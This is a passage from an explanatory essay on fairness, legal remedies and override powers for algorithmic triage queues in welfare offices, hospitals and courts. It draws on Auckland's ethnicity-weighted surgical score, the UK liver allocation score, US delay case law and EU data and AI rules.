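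Two features of the study make unfair waits harder to find. First, it measures time from the first recorded activity of a visit to the last, which includes treatment as well as waiting. An elderly patient who needs more tests will have a longer visit even if she saw a doctor immediately. Second, it groups patients by the nurses' ratings. If a nurse rates a woman's heart attack as less urgent than it is, the patient may wait as long as everyone else at the lower level, and the comparison will show no gap. A hospital can check for this by also comparing patients who left with the same diagnosis.

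### Changing only the patient's background

Researchers can test whether a patient's background affects a language model's answer by changing only the background in the case description. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care more often for some groups, including patients described as Black or homeless, and advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

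Rating one patient as more urgent delays others with the same symptoms, so an upward shift is also an error unless there is a medical reason for it. A homeless man with an infected foot, for example, may be in more danger than a man with the same infection who can rest at home. Doctors therefore have to review the changed answers and decide which are justified.

*Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames et al., 2024) used a similar test to study nurses. The researchers trained models on triage records from a hospital in Bordeaux, then switched the patient's sex in the records. The models tended to rate the same record as less severe when the patient was a woman. The models had learned from the nurses' ratings, so the nurses had probably done the same.

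Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital should repeat the test with its own letters on the model it plans to use. Passing would not show that the model detects urgent cases equally well in every group. Even if the word "refugee" has no effect on its output, the model can miss a larger share of urgent cases among refugees because their letters are shorter or an interpreter left out a symptom.

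### Corrections and what they cost

An office that finds a gap can narrow it in several ways. The table shows three of them applied to the first-language and second-language applicants, with the first-language figure first in each pair.

| Version of the queue | Urgent waits (days) | Routine waits (days) | Harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.2 and 5.2 | 10.3 and 10.3 | 15.6 |
| Better inputs, using none of the officer's time | 2.2 and 2.2 | 10.7 and 10.7 | 13.0 |
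| Better inputs, using 2% of her time | 2.6 and 2.6 | 13.7 and 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Lower threshold for the second-language group | 2.5 and 2.5 | 11.8 and 9.5 | 13.4 |
| Large bonus for the second-language group | 3.1 and 1.7 | 18.8 and 2.5 | 13.3 |

Improving the tool's inputs is the best correction if it takes little staff time. In this example, it raises the tool's sensitivity for second-language applicants to 90%. Software that corrects spelling or translates applications takes no staff time. But if the officer spends 2% of her time telephoning applicants about unclear answers, her load rises from 0.90 to 0.92 and the average wait rises from 9 days to 11.5. The correction then does more harm than the gap it removes, unless the calls save her work later or the office hires someone else to make them.

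With a separate threshold, the tool flags second-language applicants at a lower score. In the table, this finds 90% of their urgent cases but also flags 30% of their routine ones. Urgent cases in both groups then wait equally long, but first-language applicants with routine cases wait a day and a half longer than before, and more than two days longer than second-language applicants with equally routine cases.

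Adding points for disadvantage is less precise, because it moves a whole group up without identifying its urgent cases. The bonus in the table puts every unflagged second-language case ahead of every unflagged first-language one. This reduces total harm, because urgent cases that the tool missed are handled sooner, but routine first-language cases then wait seven times as long as routine second-language ones. A smaller bonus would reduce harm less and create a smaller gap in waits.

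Designers who award points should work out how many days of waiting those points are worth. Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024), the report of an independent panel, gives the example of a surgical score in the country's Southern district. A routine patient earned about 1.3 points for a year of waiting. Māori and Pacific patients got one point at the start, equivalent to 280 days of waiting, and patients from the most deprived areas got three, equivalent to 840 days. The designers had intended urgency and waiting together to make up as much as 40% of the total score.

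Reserved shares guarantee each group a proportion of the fast-track places. They help only if the office can tell which cases should get the extra places. Once the tool has flagged all the second-language cases it can, only one in ten of those left is urgent. If the office fills the extra places from these at random, nine in ten go to routine cases.

When a score predicts well for every group, equal shares can be achieved with little loss in overall results. In their Los Angeles housing simulation, Tang and colleagues found that making either allocation or outcomes fair by race only slightly reduced the number of people leaving homelessness. But equal shares do not guarantee equal results. Los Angeles had allocated housing at equal rates across racial groups, but Black residents of its most supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than others.

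A maximum wait requires no information about groups and protects anyone the score ranks too low, whatever the reason. It delays the cases that would otherwise have gone first, and it may come too late for an urgent case. In the officer's queue, an urgent case that the score misses waits about eleven days on average, so a thirty-day limit would seldom help. Limits do more good in long queues, such as the one for planned procedures in New Zealand's northern region, where 1,770 of the 23,954 people waiting in July 2022 had waited more than a year.

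When two cases are almost equally urgent, the office can draw lots. If two claims each need a day's work and cause 10 and 9.8 units of harm per day of delay, taking the wrong one first adds 0.2 units of harm, so a coin toss adds 0.1 on average. The draw also prevents a small bias in the scores from deciding who goes first. Andreswari and colleagues mention lotteries as a possible fair alternative for patients with similar conditions.

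Taking near-equal cases in order of arrival would, like a lottery, avoid relying on small differences in score, but arrival dates can reflect advantage. In New Zealand, patients who pay to see a specialist privately can join the public surgical list sooner. A lottery leaves applicants uncertain, though the office can reduce this by drawing once, when the case arrives, and telling the applicant the result. Tang and colleagues warn that treating people with the same characteristics differently looks unfair to officials and applicants, but in a queue one person has to go first even when two cases are identical.

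The law limits how an office may correct waits for a group that shares a protected trait, such as race, sex or age. New Zealand allows good-faith measures to help groups disadvantaged by discrimination, but Health New Zealand's panel notes that they must be rational and proportionate to the disadvantage. Britain's Equality Act 2010 permits different treatment by age if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act is stricter about race, and an office would generally have to show that it was taking proportionate positive action to overcome a disadvantage. In the United States, a public body that sorts people by race must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Separate racial thresholds would probably fail that test. Better inputs, maximum waits and lotteries carry much less legal risk because they can apply to everybody.

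### Ethnicity in Auckland's surgical score

During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors in Auckland saw that Māori and Pacific patients were overrepresented among those waiting for surgery. An analyst and a surgeon in the urology department developed a score, the Equity Adjustor, to change the order in which staff booked patients. From 31 October 2022 the hospital district applied it to all its waiting lists for planned procedures. A year later, about 33,500 people were on those lists.

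Health New Zealand's *Equity Adjusted Risk Score* (2021) describes an early version of the score. Surgeons had already put each patient in a priority category, from P1 (urgent) to P4 (least urgent). A P3 patient began to earn points on the fiftieth day of waiting, at two points a day, or three with the equity adjustment. P3 patients with the adjustment therefore reached 60 points on day 69 instead of day 79. P4 patients with the adjustment reached 60 points on day 129 instead of day 159.

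The later version counted clinical priority, time waited, ethnicity, deprivation and whether the patient lived outside Auckland. Ethnicity affected the score far more than deprivation or location did. A patient from the most deprived tenth of areas got only 0.18 extra points a day, and the panel's charts show that deprivation and location together barely changed a score over a year. In urology, a Māori P3 patient could overtake a P1 patient who was neither Māori nor Pacific and had waited equally long, but not before day 145, by which time staff would have booked most P1 patients. Clinicians could override the order.

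In June 2023 a radio station's website reported that some surgeons objected to the score, and it became an issue in that year's election. David Seymour, leader of the ACT Party, made the critics' best argument in *Race-based Waitlists Indefensible*. He argued that if the factors for clinical need, time waited, location and poverty work as intended, adding ethnicity can only make someone in greater need wait longer. The score could indeed give very little weight to poverty when the patient was of European descent.

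Defenders replied that those four factors do not capture the whole disadvantage. Maxine Ronald, a surgeon quoted in the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*, pointed to breast cancer. Māori women have the same survival whether they come from rich or poor areas, while other women's survival varies with how deprived their area is. A score that counted only deprivation would miss whatever causes this. Loring, Reid and colleagues (2024) defend targeting services by ethnicity as good medical practice in *Ethnicity is an evidence-based marker of need*.

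The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons also said in *College of Surgeons supports adding an equity lens to patient prioritisation* (2023) that the score was "not a zero-sum game". That is wrong about waiting time, because with a fixed number of operations, moving some patients up makes others wait longer. It could still be right about harm, if the patients who moved up were losing more by waiting than those who moved down.

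Nobody collected the data to settle this. Health New Zealand's panel found that the developers had never used regression to estimate how much each factor lengthened waits. They chose the points from general impressions of the data and discussions with staff, then adjusted them. An analyst could have compared waits among Māori, Pacific and other patients with the same priority, deprivation and location. Equal waits would have made Seymour's objection strong, while the size of any gap would have indicated how many points were needed.

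The available figures are mixed. In May 2020, P4 patients on the urology list had waited an average of 103 days if they were Māori, 104 if they were Pacific and 100 if they were neither. In P3, Pacific patients had waited 118 days, but Māori patients had waited 57, slightly less than the 60 for everyone else. These figures cover only people still on the list, so they are weak evidence of how long patients waited in total.

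A chart in several reports shows the longest P4 waits becoming equal across ethnic groups after the score was introduced. But only 35 people in the Auckland district were in P4 in July 2022, so a few patients could have produced the change.

The panel could not determine whether the score had reduced inequities, partly because hospitals had introduced other measures at the same time. It found no evidence of harm, but hospitals do not routinely record what happens to people's health while they wait. It concluded that such a score was legally and ethically justifiable, but that this one had not followed best practice. It also concluded that hospitals already using the score should continue, under conditions, until a national plan replaced it.

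Health New Zealand rejected that last recommendation and dropped the score, as RNZ's *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists* (2024) reported in August. The agency wanted "a fundamental relook" and had not decided whether to adopt another tool. Dropping the score was reasonable because nobody could measure its effects. But returning to the old system also risked unfairness, because the panel had found clear evidence that Māori, Pacific, poor and rural patients waited longer under it.

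A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Needs-based Service Provision* (2024) told agencies to consider all other variables before automatically using ethnicity to determine need. It allows targeted services but requires evidence of a disparity and of why general services cannot fix it, an analysis Auckland's developers had skipped.

On 2 July 2026, New Zealand's Parliament passed an act that makes timely access to care a purpose of the health system and binds health agencies to government targets, according to the New Zealand Government's *Patients now the focus of the health system* (2026). The act also repeals principles that called for Māori and other groups to have access to services in proportion to their health needs. The committee's version of the New Zealand Parliament's *Healthy Futures (Pae Ora) Amendment Bill* (2025) kept the earlier purpose of achieving equity in health outcomes.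 Designers of a future score could therefore still aim for equity, but they would need much better evidence.

### Age and the UK liver score

Britain's dispute over livers is about age, and it arose from what the allocation score predicts rather than from explicit points. Since 2018 a national scheme has offered most livers from deceased donors to the adult with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The score estimates how much of the next five years the patient would live with the transplant and without it, and the difference is the benefit.

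The five-year limit can put an older patient ahead of a younger one who would gain more years over a lifetime. In an invented example, two patients have equally diseased livers. The 30-year-old would live for 3.6 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, a benefit of 1.0 year. The 62-year-old would live for 2.6 years without it and 4.2 with it, a benefit of 1.6 years, so he gets the liver. Over a lifetime, the younger patient might gain 25 years and the older one ten, but the score ignores everything after the fifth year. Youth also counts against her in the first part of the calculation, because younger people tend to survive longer without a transplant.

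After the scheme began, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Critics argue that such a patient may become too sick for surgery while she waits, and that she has had fewer years of life than the people ahead of her.

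The scheme's defenders can point out that mortality on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplantation did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became similar across age groups. The score therefore made the queue more equal if the measure is deaths while waiting, but less equal for younger adults if the measure is whether people with equally diseased livers wait equally long.

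Both sides describe real effects, but the five-year limit is hard to reconcile with the scheme's stated purpose. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers, and most of a young patient's gain comes after year five. A longer horizon would count more of that gain, but it would rely on less certain predictions, and some older patients who now get a liver in time would die. Reserving a share of livers for younger adults would involve the same trade-off more openly.

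NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, could publish how the order of patients would change with a ten-year horizon and how many extra deaths on the list it would expect. Doctors, patients and ministers could then debate whether to make that change. The agency updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to one of its monitoring reports. It still offers livers through the national scheme under its current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

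## Giving people notice, reasons and a way to challenge their place

Comparing waits across groups can show that a tool misses too many urgent cases in one group, but it doesn't help an applicant whose case is in the wrong place in the queue. She needs to know where her case is and why, and to have a way to get it moved.

Denise, the invented claimant with a worsening spinal condition, is one such applicant. She wrote "back pain" on her form, although a letter at her clinic describes pressure on her spinal cord. The software read only the form and ranked her claim as routine, so an examiner will decide it in the seventh month instead of the third. Her rent arrears will grow while she waits, even though the agency has not refused her anything.

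### Delay as a kind of refusal

Officials can argue that they owe Denise no special procedure, because a ranking only sets the order of work. The legal test for disability will be the same in month seven as in month three, and if she wins she will receive back payments. Every office has to take its cases in some order, and nobody has a right to a particular place. If each claimant could demand a hearing about her place, staff would spend their time on hearings instead of claims. India's draft court regulations similarly class the listing of cases as administration.

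A long enough delay works as a refusal, as it does for a tenant whose hearing comes after her eviction. Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, place delay and refusal on a continuum, where a sufficiently long delay can become a withholding. A patient person can wait out a delay only if it eventually ends. Judge Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, cites an earlier ruling in which an agency's inaction amounted to an order denying relief.

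Each argument is right about some waits. The procedure a person is owed should depend on how much she would lose by waiting in her current place instead of the one she says she should have. If two neighbours' boundary dispute moves back by two days, a published rule is enough. Denise stands to lose four months of income and perhaps her home, so she should get more than a published rule.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and the value of a letter

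In 1972 a state agency wrote to George Eldridge that his disability seemed to have ended. It gave its reasons and invited a reply. He answered that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. It stopped his benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him in Mathews v. Eldridge, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. The Court weighed three factors:

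- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that extra safeguards would take

Denise's private interest is four months of income. The Court thought that people on disability benefits were usually at less risk of hardship than people on welfare, because eligibility does not depend on poverty and other help may be available. But it counted the length of the wait as part of the harm, and Eldridge faced a wait of more than a year for a hearing and decision.

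The risk of error in her case is high because software that reads only a form has no access to a clinic's files. A letter listing the facts the agency used and inviting her to correct them would probably catch the mistake. An oral hearing would add little, since the proof is a document. The Court relied on similar safeguards when it ruled against Eldridge, who could see his file, read a summary of the evidence and answer in writing.

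The government's interest supports the same conclusion. A letter costs little, while a hearing for every postponed claimant would take staff away from deciding claims. So the three factors support giving Denise notice, a short reason and a chance to reply in writing, but not a hearing. There is also a limit to how long her reply can go unread, because the Court requires an opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time".

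A court might never apply these factors to Denise's claim. The constitutional guarantee of due process protects property, and Eldridge was already receiving benefits, whereas Denise has only applied for them. In Lyng v. Payne (1986), the Supreme Court remarked that it had never held that applicants have a protected interest, though several federal appeals courts have held that they can. She would also have to convince a judge that postponing her claim deprives her of something. Her constitutional case is uncertain, but the three factors are still a good guide for an agency designing its own procedure.

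### Six factors for unreasonable delay

Denise could instead argue that the agency is too slow. The Administrative Procedure Act tells federal agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time" and lets courts compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. In the case that Edwards decided, usually called TRAC, consumer groups complained that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had spent almost five years without settling whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. Edwards drew six factors from earlier rulings, and most federal appeals courts now use them or something close to them:

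| Factor | Denise's claim |
|---|---|
| A "rule of reason" governs how long the agency may take | Favours the agency if other routine claims also take seven months |
| Any timetable or other sign of the speed Congress expects | Favours the agency, since Congress has declined to set deadlines for disputed disability claims |
| Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake | Favours Denise |
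| The effect of faster action on competing priorities | Favours the agency, since other claimants would wait longer |
| The nature and extent of the interests that delay harms | Favours Denise, who may lose her home |
| The court need not find any impropriety | Denise does not have to prove bad faith |

The effect on competing priorities often decides lawsuits over delay. The Mashpee Wampanoag of Cape Cod had petitioned the federal government to recognise them as a tribe. When they sued, their petition had spent five years on a first-come list and was still third in line. A trial judge ordered a decision within a year. Ginsburg (2003), in *Mashpee Wampanoag Tribal Council, Inc. v. Norton*, sent the case back because the judge had disregarded the other petitioners. His opinion relied on an earlier case, Barr Laboratories, in which the court refused to help a maker of generic drugs, although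 every other factor favoured it, because putting the company at the head of the queue would have moved all the others back one space, with "no net gain".

Moving someone up can still reduce harm if she loses more by waiting than the people who move back. Drug companies in a first-come queue may well all lose about the same amount by waiting. Denise, however, is in a queue that the agency ranks. If its criteria put a compressed spinal cord ahead of ordinary back pain, she is asking for the place those criteria give her. The court in Mashpee left room for this argument by stressing that nothing showed the agency had treated Barr differently from anyone else.

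To make the argument, she has to know the criteria and how the software applied them. The criteria also have to bind the agency. Gavoor and Platt explain that a court can compel only a discrete action that the agency has a duty to take, so an internal guideline on ranking might give her nothing to enforce.

Gavoor and Platt found that people who sue an agency over delay usually lose, based on 103 published appeals court opinions issued between 1992 and 2022. Their count leaves out settlements and cases that ended because the agency finally acted, so suing may work more often than they found. The results are also hard to predict. According to a report they cite, courts have ruled a five-month delay unlawful and a ten-year delay lawful.

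In one unusual success, the D.C. Circuit (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington that also decided TRAC and Mashpee, gave the FCC six months to explain the legal basis for a set of rules. The court had first asked for that explanation six years earlier and threatened to cancel the rules if the FCC missed the deadline. The order did not put one applicant ahead of others in a line.

### Heckler v. Day and deadlines for everyone

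Judges who hesitate to move one claimant ahead could instead order the agency to speed up for everyone. A federal judge in Vermont tried this after Leon Day lost his disability benefits and waited 167 days for the state agency to reconsider, then another 173 for a hearing. The judge looked at 77 randomly selected cases and found that reconsideration had taken more than 90 days in 27 of them, each time because of the agency's inefficiency. He set a limit of 90 days for reconsideration and another 90 for a hearing, and ordered interim benefits for claimants whom the agency kept waiting too long.

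The Supreme Court struck down the deadlines by five votes to four in *Heckler v. Day*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 84-22c* (1984). The government did not dispute that the delays in the sample were unlawful. The majority reasoned that Congress had considered deadlines almost every year since 1975 and had always declined to impose them, for fear that staff would decide claims quickly and badly. Marshall dissented because he considered the Vermont deadlines feasible and found that they took no resources from other states. After the ruling, the trial judge withdrew his order and, as Feinberg recounts in *Barnett v. Bowen*, dismissed the class action.

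The majority left courts free to order relief for an individual claimant. But Barr Laboratories discourages such orders because they move one person ahead of others. Together, the two rulings leave someone like Denise with little chance of winning on delay alone. They also favour people who can afford a lawyer, since an agency may decide a claim just to end a lawsuit. Congress could change this by setting deadlines and paying for the staff to meet them. Meanwhile, the agency's own procedure will help most claimants more than the courts will.

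### The right to a speedy trial

Accused people have a stronger right to a timely decision than benefit claimants. The US Constitution guarantees them a speedy trial, and in Barker v. Wingo (1972) the Supreme Court set out four factors for judging whether a state has broken that guarantee: the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the defendant demanded a trial, and the prejudice he suffered. Kentucky had postponed Willie Barker's murder trial for more than five years. The Court still ruled against him, largely because the delay had done little damage to his defence and he had not objected to the first eleven postponements.

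Under Barker, delay caused by overcrowded courts counts less heavily against the government than deliberate delay, but it still counts because the government is responsible for the overcrowding. In the benefit cases, however, judges have tended to treat staff shortages as a problem for Congress.

Suppose listing software wrongly ranks a prisoner's trial as routine, and he waits fourteen months instead of five. Under the speedy-trial test in Barker v. Wingo, the delay would probably be long enough for a court to examine, since American courts generally examine delays that approach a year. The software error would probably count as negligence, and nine extra months in jail are a serious harm. But the test also considers whether he objected to the delay, and he may never have done so if nobody told him that the software had moved his case back. He needs notice to protect his right. The test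 also doesn't help with shorter delays, such as a bail hearing held four days late, and its remedy is dismissal of the charges, which judges are reluctant to order.

In Hussainara Khatoon v. Home Secretary, State of Bihar (1979), India's Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to life and liberty includes a speedy trial. The prisoners in the case had no lawyers to demand one, and people in Bihar's jails had waited for trial longer than the maximum sentence for the offences they were accused of. The court ordered releases and said that a state cannot avoid this duty by pleading a lack of money or staff. In 2002, however, it refused to set fixed time limits after which every trial must end, much as the American court had refused deadlines for disability claims.

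A later Indian statute, the criminal procedure code in force since July 2024, generally entitles prisoners awaiting trial to bail once they have served half the maximum sentence, or a third if it is their first offence. There are exceptions, such as charges that carry life imprisonment. Once a prisoner qualifies, the head of the jail must apply to the court, so the prisoner does not have to know the rule, count the days or write a letter. Designers of triage systems could copy this for anyone who is unlikely to complain.

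### European rules on scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the score. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are tighter when the decision uses health data.

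In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an office to avoid these rules by having an employee approve the software's list. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would not have to explain the score to her, although it understood it, and the lender would owe her an explanation it might be unable to give.

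The reasoning in SCHUFA could also cover a triage score that staff follow almost automatically, even if an official signs the list. It would not cover a score that an examiner actually weighs against other information. The effect on the person must also be significant, which probably includes four months without income but not a two-day change in the date of a boundary dispute. Because SCHUFA was about credit, a claimant in a public queue would be asking judges to extend it.

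In February 2025 the Court also clarified, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, what explanation people can demand. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An acceptable explanation could show how different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell Denise that a diagnosis of pressure on the spinal cord would have moved her claim to the urgent group. British judges may take these rulings into account but are not bound by them.

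### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including human oversight, record-keeping and telling people that such a system helps to make decisions about them. The law firm Arthur Cox lists access to essential services and the administration of justice among the areas where systems can fall into this class. Triage tools are covered unevenly:

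| Software | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Triage of emergency patients | High-risk, because the Act lists it |
| Assessing eligibility for public benefits | High-risk, because the Act lists it |
| Putting benefit claims in order | Unclear |
| Helping judges research or apply the law | High-risk, because the Act lists it |
| Setting court dates | Probably not high-risk if it is purely administrative |

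Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, emergency patient triage systems "may qualify" as high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. For benefits systems, the classification may depend largely on what the score predicts. Estimating how likely an examiner is to approve a claim comes close to assessing eligibility, whereas estimating the harm of waiting does not, although mistakes in that estimate could hurt claimants just as much.

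For courts, the Act's introductory text excludes administrative tasks that do not affect justice in individual cases. A regulator could reasonably say that a tool for scheduling bail hearings does affect justice, since a late hearing keeps someone in jail.

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception that suppliers may also rely on, for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A supplier could argue that its tool changes only the timing of a decision. That argument should fail for most triage scores, because the Act denies the exception to systems that profile people. A score that evaluates someone's health or finances from their data is very likely profiling.

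The Act's high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026, the date given in older guides. Software already in use before the rules begin generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but software meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefit agency that installs a high-risk system in 2026 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for almost four years before these duties apply.

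Most of the rest of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out. That includes Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. But the provisions that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so an agency could argue that the right does not yet cover any system. Until December 2027, a claimant can rely more safely on the GDPR. The Commission's guidelines on classification are still a draft, and the final version is due by August 2027.

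### A procedure that would work for Denise

The agency should start by publishing its categories and the facts that put a claim in each. Applicants will tailor their claims to any published list, as Indian lawyers expect to do with listing software, so the list should favour facts that a document can prove, such as a diagnosis or an eviction notice, over phrases such as "severe hardship".

Within a few days of applying, Denise should receive a notice that fits on one page:

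> Your claim is in the routine group because your form mentions back pain but gives no diagnosis. Most claims in this group take six to eight months. A diagnosis of pressure on the spinal cord would move your claim to the urgent group. If you have this diagnosis, you can telephone us or send the clinic's letter.

The notice contains the person's category and expected wait, a reason for the result and the fact that would change it. The expected wait should be a range based on recent cases. When the backlog is growing, this estimate will be too optimistic, so the office should send a new one if the wait lengthens.

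Most mistakes like hers need only a correction. A clerk can add the diagnosis, run the score again and tell her the new category within two working days. She should not have to prove that the first score was unreasonable or learn how the model works.

Some complaints need a person's judgement. Carlos, whose records are at six clinics, may have given every fact correctly and still be in the wrong group because his claim is hard to document. The reviewer should have the power to change his place, and should read his file rather than only confirm that the software ran properly.

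The deadline for a review should be short compared with the extra wait in dispute, perhaps a tenth of it. For Denise's four months, that is about eight working days. For a patient who may have to wait three more weeks for a clinic, it is two days. A prisoner whose bail hearing has slipped from Thursday to Monday needs an answer the same day.

A reviewer who refuses to move a case should record why in a sentence or two. Relatives, clinics and jail staff should be able to ask for a case to be moved on someone's behalf, because people a tool ranks too low may be too ill or too poorly educated to ask for themselves.

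### Reviews take time from the same queue

The main objection is that reviewing people's places in the queue takes staff away from deciding cases. The Supreme Court made a similar argument in Mathews, warning that the cost of protecting undeserving claimants may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". If 5% of 1,000 applicants ask for a review and each review takes half a day, the reviews take 25 staff days.

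That matters a great deal in a busy office, even though it sounds small. The single officer is busy 90% of the time, and of 1,000 cases, her tool with 80% sensitivity misses 40 urgent ones. Suppose 50 people ask for a review as soon as they apply, and she handles reviews before other work. Suppose also that 20 of the 50 are missed urgent cases, and she moves all 20 into the flagged group.

| Arrangement for 1,000 cases | Staff days | Wait for unflagged cases (days) | Harm per case |
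|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| 50 half-day reviews by the officer | 25 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| 50 half-day reviews by extra staff | 25 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| 40 ten-minute corrections and 10 half-day reviews by the officer | 6 | 12.5 | 13.9 |

The reviews cause more harm than they prevent when the officer does them all herself, even though two in five succeed. The extra work raises her load from 0.90 to about 0.92, and everybody in the unflagged group waits more than four days longer, including the 20 urgent applicants whom the tool missed and who did not ask for a review. The reviews reduce harm if the office pays somebody else to do them. They also reduce harm if a quick correction is enough for most of the people who ask, including the 20 urgent applicants among them whom the tool missed.

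An office should therefore budget for reviews before it promises them, and settle as many as it can by correcting facts. It also has to track how many people request them. Because a request is free and might save months, it is worth making even on weak grounds, and the tool leaves 760 of the 1,000 cases unflagged. If more than 22% of all applicants sought a half-day review from this officer, she could not keep up. To prevent that, the office can allow one full review per case unless the facts change, and skip the review when nothing the applicant says could move the case to another group.

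A fee would also reduce the number of requests, but it would deter poor applicants most. A clearer notice is better, because someone who can see that the facts about her are right and that her group fits the published criteria has less reason to make one.

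## Deciding who may override the ranking

Somebody in the office needs the power to override the system and grant an applicant's request for an earlier place in the queue. The office also has to decide who can change the rule for a whole class of cases and who can stop the system. Those two powers affect far more people, and the person best placed to move one case may not be the right person to hold them.

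### Moving a case, changing a rule, stopping the system

Suppose a hospital uses software to grade referral letters, and one clinic starts sending faint scans that the software can't read. Patients from that clinic end up in the routine group, however ill they are. A nurse who notices could move one patient up. A manager could order staff to read all of that clinic's letters themselves. Or the hospital could stop using the software.

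| Who | Moving one case | Changing the rule for a class | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line staff | Read the file and can act in minutes, but may favour whoever phones | Notice a pattern early, but might each fix it differently | See a fault first, but might switch off a tool they merely dislike |
| Supervisor | Can compare cases across staff, but adds a delay | Knows the staffing, but answers for the office's figures | Can organise work without the tool, but may have chosen it |
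| Judge or clinician | Knows what waiting would do, but has little time | Has authority over priorities, but may not know how the software works | Can halt a danger to prisoners or patients, but sees only part of the queue |
| Independent reviewer | Has no stake in the figures, but sees few cases and sees them late | Can compare groups, but doesn't answer for the budget | Has no reason to protect the tool, but may take weeks to act |

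Line staff and clinicians are usually the best people to move single cases, because they read the files. Supervisors should keep some say over the order too. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received their lists of cases from either managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers' lists with the algorithm's cut timely completion by 5 percentage points, which may be because managers knew which analyst suited which case. The researchers separately randomised suggested completion dates, which raised timely completion by about 4 points without reducing anyone's discretion. The experiment measured punctuality rather than harm, but it gives a reason not to remove managers from the process to save time.

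Changing the order for a whole class of cases amounts to changing the weights, so the official or judge who set the weights should decide it. An office can't count on staff to undo a bad rule one case at a time. US immigration officers use a risk tool when they decide whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so recommendations to detain became much more common. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release somebody.

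A supervisor on duty should be able to stop the system easily, but a needless stop does harm. In the queue of the single officer who is busy nine-tenths of the time, going back to first come, first served would raise the harm per case from 14.8 units to 25.2 if the tool was working with 80% sensitivity. If a fault had made the tool's flags random, urgent cases would already be waiting nine days on average, the same as under first come, first served, so stopping would make no difference on average. A stop reduces harm when a fault pushes urgent cases below routine ones. At the hospital with the faint scans, this is happening only to one clinic's patients, so staff should take that clinic's letters out of the software and leave the rest in.

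A sensible arrangement lets any supervisor pause the tool for a day and requires an independent reviewer to agree before it restarts. This way, the person who bought the tool can't decide alone that a fault is fixed.

### When moving one case reduces harm

A slot is the time staff take to handle one case. If all cases take equally long, a case moved ahead of k others is handled k slots sooner, and each case it passes is handled one slot later. The move reduces total harm only if a slot of delay does more harm to the moved case than it does, on average, to the cases it passes.

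For example, a case might move ahead of 40 others, two of them urgent. Each slot of delay would do 10 units of harm to an urgent case and 1 unit to a routine case.

- Harm to the cases passed: 2 × 10 + 38 × 1 = 58 units, or 1.45 per case
- Harm saved if the moved case is urgent: 40 × 10 = 400 units
- Harm saved if it is routine: 40 × 1 = 40 units

If p is the probability that the case is urgent, its expected delay harm is 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p. That exceeds 1.45 when p is above 0.05. The officer should therefore move the case if she thinks it is more than 5% likely to be urgent.

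The 5% threshold is also the share of urgent cases among the 40. With two levels of harm and equal handling times, a case must be more likely to be urgent than the average case it passes. The required probability therefore depends on how far up the queue the case moves. The tool with 80% sensitivity flags 24 cases in 100, of which 16 are urgent, so a case should be more than two-thirds likely to be urgent to go ahead of flagged cases. Weak evidence is enough to move it to the head of the routine group.

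The threshold also depends on handling time. If the case needs twice as much work as the others, it delays each case it passes by two slots instead of one, which doubles the harm from delay to 116 units and raises the threshold to 21%.

### When only people with lawyers can ask

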